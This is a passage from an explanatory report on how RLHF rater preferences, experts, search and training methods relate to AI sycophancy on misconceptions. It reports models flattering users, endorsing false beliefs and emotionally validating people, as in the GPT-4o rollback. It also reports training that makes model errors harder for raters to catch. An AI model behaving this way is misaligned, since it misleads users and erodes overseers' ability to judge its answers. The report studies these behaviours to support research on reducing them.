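### What raters reward in existing collections

Evidence about the raters' own lean has to come from their votes. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a collection of comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight $\alpha_i$ and predicts that raters prefer the first answer with probability

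$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability, and $\phi_i$ is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ depending on which answer has more of feature $i$.

This simple model predicted 71.3% of votes on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same collection. The 23 features therefore capture much of what can be predicted about the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

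Raters therefore favored both agreement with the user and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong. The analysis doesn't show which one raters favored more in those cases, because it gives each feature a single weight across all comparisons, whether the user was right or wrong. It also relies on GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful, and GPT-4 could have counted an answer that supports a subtle misconception as the truthful one.

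Sharma and colleagues also tested how Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on these comparisons, affects an assistant, with mixed results. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated the poem mistakes more often and more often praised work that the user liked. The covariance result allows the same reward model to reduce a behaviour in one case and increase it in another, because the change depends on the answers the starting model tends to give as well as on the scores.

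Himaghna Bhattacharjee, Yasha Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published the most detailed study of whether raters reward agreement with mistakes, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, in October 2026. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate, on a seven-step scale, how strongly each answer supported it. The comparisons came from hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose raters were in five countries.

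The "margin for agreement" in the table is the share of pairs where raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one. The third column gives the same margin for inappropriate agreement, where an answer supports a claim it should have challenged. The last column leaves out pairs where both answers or neither did this, and can be calculated from the paper's figures.

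| Collection | Margin for agreement (points) | Margin for inappropriate agreement (points) | Where one answer agreed inappropriately, share of votes it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 | 50% |

The more agreeable answer was often the better one. When users made valid factual claims, the margin in favour of agreement was about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. Raters also disliked answers that wrongly contradicted the user, by a margin of 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, twice the margin in favour of inappropriate agreement.

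Results for invalid claims varied widely. When the claims concerned moral and interpersonal matters, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. When a user was wrong but seemed open to correction, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. The Meta researchers conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

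That conclusion is reasonable, but the small margins for inappropriate agreement understate how much raters lean toward it. In more than 80% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, and those pairs add nothing to the margin. According to the theory, the remaining pairs, in which only one answer agreed inappropriately, determine the reward gap. Chatbot Arena's raters chose the inappropriate answer in 55% of them, which happens to match the worked example. That figure comes from about 2,500 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

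This figure still doesn't justify predicting a jump from 30% to 76%. The two answers in a pair also differed in length, detail and quality, and raters may have chosen the inappropriate one for those reasons. The grading was imperfect too, since when the researchers repeated it with two other language models, the three models agreed only moderately on which answers were inappropriate. The 55% is also an average over many kinds of claim, including moral ones with no settled answer.

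The study also leaves the question about subtle misconceptions open, because it doesn't record how hard each claim was to recognise as false. It groups obvious and subtle errors together, so good judgement on the obvious ones could hide poor judgement on the subtle ones. The language model that graded the claims may itself have mistaken some subtle errors for valid claims, in which case a vote for an answer supporting such an error would count as appropriate agreement.

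Among American raters in Community Alignment, the margin for agreement was 10.1 points on false factual claims, compared with 3.4 on valid ones. False factual claims may therefore be worth studying further, but the 10.1-point figure comes from 375 pairs built from only about 125 separate choices.

The Meta researchers also point out that raters could teach a model to agree too readily even while judging well. Suppose users are right in 80% of comparisons, where raters pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and wrong in the other 20%, where raters pick it only 40% of the time. Agreement then wins 64% of all votes. A reward model that can't distinguish the two cases will score agreeing answers about 0.58 higher (the log-odds of 64%) everywhere, including where most raters preferred the correction. More comparisons with the same mix would only make that estimate more precise. The paper recommends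 checking how many valid and invalid claims a collection contains and reweighting them before training, which requires a person or system that can identify the valid claims.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly because of how the company had used feedback from users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

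OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a shortage of ratings is unlikely to have been the problem.

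The case shows another way additional feedback can do harm. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, while the thumbs data scores it 0.8 above. If a developer adds the second score to the first with a weight $w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total once $w$ exceeds 0.375. With more thumbs data, the developer could estimate the 0.8 more precisely, but would still have to choose $w$ some other way.

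The episode is weaker evidence about raters and misconceptions. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer to their own question, whereas paid raters compare two answers. Thumbs-up feedback is therefore an extreme case of the feedback that Shapira and colleagues expect to be most biased, but the episode doesn't test their conjecture because OpenAI published no comparison with independent raters. The update also combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The worst of the behaviour was flattery and emotional validation, which many people can recognise without expert knowledge.

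The failure of OpenAI's pre-release checks is more relevant to whether extra feedback helps. OpenAI had given the new version to a small group of users and measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. The results looked good, but these tests relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward, so users who liked being agreed with would have raised the scores on both. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

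## Would experts, more time or web search fix the judgements?

The expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update prove little on their own, but they suggest improving raters' accuracy instead of collecting more votes. A developer could do this by hiring people who know the subject, giving ordinary raters more time, or letting them look things up.

### What half an hour of searching can do

GPQA is a well-known test of how far search can replace expertise. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the whole web, but got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

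Raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers, which makes a guess more likely to be right than on GPQA, where questions have four options. If everyone who didn't know a GPQA answer guessed at random, non-experts knew about 12% of the answers after half an hour of searching, and experts knew about 53%. On the same assumption, with only two options they would have scored about 56% and 77%, which puts non-experts only slightly above the 50% expected from chance.

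GPQA probably understates how useful search would be against misconceptions, because its writers chose questions that a search would not settle. By contrast, a rater could easily find in a reference work that doctors devised the keto diet to treat epilepsy. Sharma and colleagues told their raters not to consult outside sources, so a developer could remove part of the difficulty by dropping that rule. The gain would depend on whether raters used the sources and how they read them.

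### Sources that people don't open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. One was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (echidnas don't). Each question came with an AI assistant's answer, and some answers included links to three real, relevant web pages.

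When the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, the links raised participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%. When it explained its wrong answer, accuracy was lower, at 17.2% without links and 23.1% with them. More than half of the participants (189) never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, participants were right about 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect who clicked. Even when they clicked, they were right well under half the time, so a majority vote among raters like these would usually favour the falsehood.

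### Twenty minutes of research

Those who clicked spent only about two minutes on a question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) allowed much longer in *Confirmation bias*. In their second study, 106 UK-based freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For every question, participants did the following:

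1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read a long answer by GPT-4 that argued for one of the two, then revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding AI chatbots.
4. They gave a final estimate.

Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer. For a Lojban sentence, the list might suggest looking up the exact meaning of a verb.

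The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either group would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4 without any research.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to become less confident in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues offered the 39 participants in the second wave an extra \$15 for each correct answer on most of the questions, but these participants also became more confident in wrong answers.

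Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A long wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a search will often find some support. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out others. It is reasonable to trust a usually reliable source more after confirming several of its claims, and the one fact that would have exposed the error may have been hard to find.

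Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but the group was so small that the 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 82%. Their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about twice what luck alone would produce over 48 questions. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Some people without subject knowledge may therefore be much better researchers than others, and a developer might gain more by finding them than by giving everyone extra time.

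The set-up also differs from an RLHF comparison because participants read an argument for only one answer. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

### Where checking helps

People with web search do better on ordinary material. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The workers could research each sentence on the web, and 75.1% of their individual verdicts matched the reference labels. Pooling an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence raised agreement with the labels to 80.6%.

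If every verdict had been independent and equally likely to be right, five votes would have reached about 90%. The shortfall suggests that workers tended to get the same sentences wrong even when they could look things up.

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searched on the workers' behalf. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least sure of its own verdict, unaided workers were right 69.3% of the time. Workers who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7%, which they attribute to practice. By then, showing workers the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit.

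Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted factual errors in one of two long answers. Leaving out ties, non-expert raters picked the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time. Web-search checking raised the accuracy of an AI judge with simple instructions from 63% to 81%. But more detailed instructions alone raised it to 78%, and adding search to those instructions gained only two more points. Findeis and colleagues did not test web-search checking with human raters.

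A web search may now also return AI-written errors. Google often shows an AI-written summary above its results, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested these summaries on health questions. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named wrong or harmful claims that an answer should avoid. The summary contained at least one of these claims for 22.2% of those questions. A rater who looks up a subtle medical misconception may therefore find it repeated at the top of the page.

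### What changes with training in the subject

In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), more senior eye doctors were less likely to prefer an AI's answers to human ones. The doctors compared answers by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with answers by the people who wrote the cases, without knowing which was which. Residents, who are still in training, preferred AMIE's answer 67% of the time, fellows 55%, and consultants, the most senior group, 36%.

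A reward model fitted to the residents' votes would score AMIE's answers about 0.71 higher on average, while one fitted to the consultants' votes would score them about 0.58 lower. This doesn't prove the consultants right, since the doctors as a group gave AMIE higher marks on all five quality criteria, including the suitability of its diagnoses and treatments. The consultants may have spotted errors that the residents missed, or preferred answers that sounded like a colleague's.

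Some training in a subject may not be enough to catch its subtler problems. For *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), two physicians and two medical students checked labels for visual material on battlefield medicine. Each physician marked 69% of the labels correct, while the students marked 93% and 94%. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned. The physicians called labels unclear more often than wrong, so the students mostly missed reasons for doubt. They still erred towards acceptance, and feedback that errs this way would reward plausible mistakes. In a much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated medical answers from every model favourably and barely distinguished between the models.

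*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts and crowd-workers on a larger scale. It used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd-workers and two screened experts voted on every pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties as verdicts, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Over the whole collection, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how disagreements within a group are settled.

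These votes record preference rather than truth, so they can't show which group was right. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. The two groups still ranked the six models in the same order, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the reversals.

Jha expects the choice of group to affect reward models too, but tested only AI judges. Three openly available models agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. Replacing experts with an AI judge to save money could therefore bring back some of the crowd's preferences.

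### The limits of experts

Experts are expensive, and each covers a narrow field. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts \$250 an hour to judge AI answers to questions about images. Part of the work needed college-level knowledge of 30 subjects, and the researchers recruited specialists for each one. The 2023 misconceptions would need a similar range of experts, since a physiologist who knows about veins may know nothing about the founding of Weight Watchers.

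Yasunaga and colleagues' experts rejected about 40% of the responses that reached the right final answer in the knowledge and mathematics questions, because of flawed reasoning that an answer key could not reveal. But three experts judged each response, and in pilot rounds they were unanimous about correctness only 61% of the time. This rose to 75% after the researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, so some of the early disagreement was evidently about what counted as an error. If the experts erred independently and equally often, those figures would correspond to individual accuracies of about 85% and 91%.

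In GPQA, experts disagreed with the official answer to about a third of the questions in their own field. Physicians in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) agreed only weakly on whether a clinical error was present, with a score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Experts also don't always check claims outside their own knowledge, even when they could. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), only one of ten specialists set out to check an AI system's citations. The others found wrong citations only by accident.

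### Spending the same money two ways

Suppose a developer has \$50 to spend on each pair of answers. Kim and colleagues' online workers earned about \$14.70 an hour. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, professional raters who were free to check facts completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. If every judgement takes 12 minutes, one from a non-expert costs \$2.94 and one from an expert paid \$250 an hour costs \$50, so the developer can buy 17 non-expert judgements or one expert judgement.

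The table shows the percentage of items judged correctly. The accuracies of individual raters are assumptions, and the panel figures follow from Condorcet's theorem.

| Kind of item | One non-expert | Majority of 17 non-experts | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 99 | 95 |
| Hard, most non-experts right | 65 | 90 | 85 |
| Hard, most non-experts wrong | 40 | 20 | 85 |

The panel does better than the expert on easy items, and on hard ones if 65% of non-experts are right. The expert does better once non-expert accuracy falls below about 62%, and far better once it falls below 50%.

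The uncertainty about the 2023 experiment could therefore lead a developer to buy the wrong kind of judgement. If 65% of raters would pick the truth on each of the 33 hardest misconceptions, a panel of 17 non-experts is the better purchase, because it gets 90% right against the expert's 85%. With the uneven split described earlier, the panel gets only about 70% right and the expert is better. One expert judgement on each of the 33 claims would cost \$1,650 and help to show which case applies.

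If most non-experts are wrong on more than about 5% of the items in a collection and the rest are easy, sending everything to experts gives higher overall accuracy. The developer would do better still by sending the easy items to non-experts and the hard ones to experts, but would first have to know which items are hard, and agreement among non-experts doesn't show that.

Adding a few expert votes to many non-expert ones achieves little. On an item where 40% of non-experts are right, adding one expert to the 17 raises the expected share of correct votes only to 42.5%. To bring that share above 50%, experts would have to cast more than 22% of the votes, which would take about 83% of the money at these prices. It would be cheaper to give expert votes more weight, or to use them instead of the non-expert votes.

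Researched judgements fall between the two in price. Recchia and colleagues paid \$17.50 per question, so \$50 would buy nearly three judgements. If three such raters were each right 73% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time, close to the expert's 85%. The shared errors in Jain and colleagues' data suggest the real figure would be lower.

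### When expertise changes the winner

Expertise can reverse the error when specialists have settled a question but the public still believes something else, as with the misconceptions about irrational numbers and blue veins. Any mathematician can see that $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$, and a physiologist has no reason to take the school diagram literally. If experts judge the items in their own field, and their votes aren't outweighed by those of other raters, the reward model learns to rank the correct answer higher. Raters who consult a good reference work can also correct the error.

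Hiring experts only postpones the problem if the assistant's answers eventually become too hard for them to judge as well. Experts would then have to rely on surface cues, as non-experts do now, and developers would have no better-informed group to ask. Some comparisons are already close to that point. AMIE outscored the people who wrote the eye cases, and in the primary-care study GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.28 against 0.26).

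Training can also bring that point closer by making errors harder to find, even if the questions get no harder. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, programmers approved more of the wrong programs after the model was trained, even though they could run the code.

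## Can training cope with unreliable judgements on hard questions?

Hiring experts or giving raters more time is meant to produce a correct label for each hard item. A developer might not need those labels if, as suggested earlier, votes on plain falsehoods can teach the assistant to prefer true answers in general, including on hard questions like the one about veins. This is the best reply to the case against non-expert feedback, because it could be right even if raters misjudge hard claims, provided the assistant doesn't have to learn their errors.

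### Learning from easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested a simple version of this idea, known as easy-to-hard generalisation. They took four sets of questions, from primary-school science to college physics, and sorted them mostly by how hard they are for people, using measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They gave language models correct answers to the easy questions only, then tested them on the hard ones. Their measure compares three accuracies on the hard questions:

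$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{None}}{\text{Hard}-\text{None}}$$

"Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after training on easy or hard questions, and "None" is the accuracy with no training examples. If a model scores 50% with no training examples, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the measure is 80%.

Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard test questions that came from training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that the labels mostly draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy questions do this about as well as hard ones. They also found that training on easy questions can work better when the labels on hard questions contain more mistakes, as they do with misconceptions. But the benefit may start to decline once the gap in difficulty between the training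 and test questions is large enough.

A month earlier, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had studied what happens when the labels come from a supervisor who is often wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they used a small model in place of the human.

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and recorded its answers to new questions, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those answers.
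3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see the best it could do.

The share of the gap that the student closes is

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On a large set of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when they added a training term that rewards confident predictions, which lets the student overrule labels it disagrees with. However, the method did poorly at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is a reward model's job. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people unless researchers improved it.

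The measure also overstates how much the weak labels help, because a large model may outperform its supervisor without any labels. Hase and colleagues saw this in their experiments, so they compared against the unaided model instead.

A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's performance. The supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, and the student must stop training before it starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes. People tend to be poorly calibrated on misconceptions, since Koriat found that on questions most people get wrong, those who are wrong tend to be more confident than those who are right.

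### Hard for people or hard for models

Later results are less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, split each of six question sets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped less the further the test level was from the training level, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. The pattern was broadly similar in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

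Kordi and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by how thousands of language models performed on it. In their formula, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$, so a hard question is one that models tend to fail. These difficulty scores had little to do with human measures such as school grade. They therefore argue that earlier studies mixed up easy and hard questions and overestimated how well training carries over.

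With misconceptions, however, the labels are unreliable because people find the claims hard to judge. A claim that fools people but that the assistant could refute is hard by the 2024 measures and easy by the newer one. The newer result therefore weakens the reply only where the assistant is confused too. Some of the misconceptions in the 2023 sycophancy experiment may have confused Claude 2, whose own uncertainty defined the difficulty levels. A current model would probably know most of the answers.

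Neither study trained reward models on human votes. Kordi and colleagues mention earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who found that reward models can generalise from easy tasks to hard ones even when models trained to give answers may not. That is encouraging because RLHF depends on the reward model generalising.

### Two lessons from the same votes

When raters reject the claim that vaccines are dangerous, their votes fit two rules, "prefer the true answer" and "prefer the answer that raters believe". The rules agree on every claim that raters judge well, so no number of easy comparisons can separate them. They differ on claims that raters misjudge, such as a misconception about veins.

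When most votes on hard claims are wrong, training on them favours a reward model that predicts the votes over one that consistently favours the truth. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 comparisons concern easy claims, on which 90% of votes go to the truth, and 200 concern subtle misconceptions, on which 40% do. One reward model predicts that the truth will win 90% of the time on every claim, while another predicts the actual votes. They fit the easy comparisons equally well, but on the other 200 the average loss is 1.42 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so training favours the second. Without those 200 comparisons the models would tie, and the result would depend on which rule the network learns more easily, but the developer would have to know which comparisons to remove.

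Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment made the wrong rule unusually hard to learn. GPT-4 may never have learned what mistakes a much smaller model makes, whereas a system trained on human writing will probably have learned a lot about what people think. They also warned that GPT-4's abilities might be easier to draw out than superhuman ones, because its training text showed people doing these tasks well. This warning matters less for misconceptions, since that text also includes physiology textbooks.

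In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something other than truth stands out to a model. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The prompt also mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods for getting the model to identify the right solution lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to a solution instead reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense reduced it by less than 2.

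The methods included a version of easy-to-hard training, in which a simple classifier trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reads the model's internal activity. In another test, the methods had to sort statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact into true and false. The easy-to-hard classifier and all but one group of the other methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

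The easy-to-hard classifier did better at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the available training examples were safe, the classifier with a 70-billion-parameter model had an 87% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, compared with at most 75% for every other method. With the smaller model, it reached only 67%. Clean labels on easy items can therefore help even when they come from an unrelated subject. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results make it a serious possibility that RLHF teaches the wrong rule, but do not show that it does.

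A developer might try to avoid teaching raters' beliefs by using no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model finds consistent and easy to predict from each other. The method did no better than guessing on a task built to show its limits, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to the sun. So the method can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model. Truth is probably one of these, but so is common belief, and without human labels the method has no way to distinguish the two.

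An experiment could distinguish the two rules. Researchers would need claims that experts have settled, that most raters get wrong and that the model judges correctly when asked plainly. They would train a reward model on real votes about easy claims only, then have it score corrections and sycophantic answers on the held-out claims. If the reward model has learned to prefer the truth, the correction should score higher no matter how many raters get the claim wrong. If it has learned to prefer what raters believe, the correction's advantage should shrink as more raters get the claim wrong, until the sycophantic answer scores higher. Comparing it with a second reward model, also trained on votes about similar hard claims, would show how much damage those votes do.

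### Discounting votes that raters cannot cast well

Other methods keep the hard comparisons but try to correct for the rater's error. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how likely a rater's choice is to match their real preference. The researchers report that when raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those produced by existing methods.

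*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability, $w$, which is the probability that the vote passes on the true preference instead of its opposite. If $t$ is the probability that the true preference favours the answer the rater chose, the model gives that vote the probability

$$w\,t+(1-w)(1-t)$$

In the vote on veins, 44% of raters picked the truthful answer. Let $t$ be the share who would have picked it if they judged reliably. The formula gives a $t$ of 20% if $w$ is 0.6, but 80% if $w$ is 0.4. If $w$ is exactly 0.5, the vote contains no information about $t$. The same vote could therefore mean that informed people would mostly reject the truthful answer or that they would strongly prefer it, and we can't tell which without knowing $w$ from another source.

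If every comparison had its own weight, the weights could explain any set of votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* avoids this by assuming that most comparisons are reliable and penalising departures from that assumption, so that only a minority of votes that don't fit the rest get a low weight. This could work for misconceptions if they are rare in the collection and the network has learned from the other comparisons to prefer the truth. The vote on veins would then stand out as an error. But if the network has learned what raters believe, the vote on veins fits and keeps its full weight, so the method can't steer the network towards the truth.

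Much like Dawid and Skene's method, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the reliability of each rater rather than each comparison. It also leaves out comparisons it classifies as ties. Both methods can mistakenly rate people who share a misconception as reliable.

### Modelling what the rater believes

A more ambitious approach is to work out what the rater thought was happening. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what those people believed could still learn from the reward that they value grasping.

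In their theory, people judge behaviour by its features. A list of weights, $R$, says how much a person values each feature. For a behaviour $\xi$, $\lambda(\xi)$ lists how strongly each feature is really present. For what the person observes, $o$, $\epsilon(o)$ lists how strongly the person believes each feature to be present. The true value and the person's feedback are then

$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle$$

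where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose a rater cares about two features, truth and clarity, and both answers about veins are equally clear. The rater gives the sycophantic answer 5 points and the truthful one 3. A developer who assumed the rater knew which answer was true would conclude that clarity is worth 5 points and truth is worth −2. But if the rater believed the sycophantic answer was the true one, clarity is worth 3 and truth is worth 2. The truthful answer should then get 5 points and the sycophantic one 3, the reverse of the rater's scores.

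If the rater thought the two answers were equally true, we could not learn from these scores how much the rater values truth, though we might from scores on easier claims. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about everything observed vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

The method is hard to apply to misconceptions because it assumes the developer already knows the features, the rater's beliefs and which features are really present. In the example, the developer already had to know which answer was true. The method can therefore recover what misinformed people want, but it can't identify their mistakes. Its basic version also uses numerical scores instead of comparisons.

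Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that an exact model allows, and they suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model. This proposal is untested. It also depends on whether the AI model represents "true" and "widely believed" as separate features, which is an unanswered question for easy-to-hard training too.

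### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Instead of modelling raters, a developer could correct the reward itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also gives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's belief and 0 if not, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if that belief is false and 0 if not. The corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y)\,F(x)$$

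and the penalty for each prompt with a false belief is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $s$ is again the strength of optimisation, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of the sycophantic and other answers. Among all the assistants that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the assistant that ordinary training would have given.

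In the earlier example with a constant gap of 0.20 and a strength of 10, the ratio of the weights is $e^2$ and the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap exactly. The share of sycophantic answers stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%, so the penalty prevents an increase but doesn't reduce the initial sycophancy.

The penalty can also leave a worse kind of sycophancy. In the other earlier example, truthful answers score 1, nine in ten sycophantic answers score 0, and the tenth, a convincing one, scores 5. At a strength of 1, a penalty of about 1.76 holds the sycophantic share at 30%. But it lowers the score of every sycophantic answer by the same amount, so training still favours the convincing ones. The assistant gives sycophantic answers as often as before, but about 94% of them are now convincing, up from 10%.

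The correction needs two detectors, one of which has to recognise agreement. For this, Shapira and colleagues suggest another language model or a classifier that reads the assistant's internal activity. They admit this detector will make mistakes, since people often imply their views and an answer can endorse a view without saying so. Training could then exploit those mistakes.

The second detector, for false beliefs, is a bigger obstacle. Without it, the penalty would also apply when the assistant agrees with users who are right, and agreement was often the better answer in the comparisons that Meta's researchers studied. A developer who could reliably detect subtle false beliefs could also label the comparisons directly. The penalty is most useful where false beliefs are easy to identify but raters still reward agreement, perhaps out of politeness.

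Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, and they leave open whether the minimal version preserves more of the other benefits of training.

### Replacing the human label

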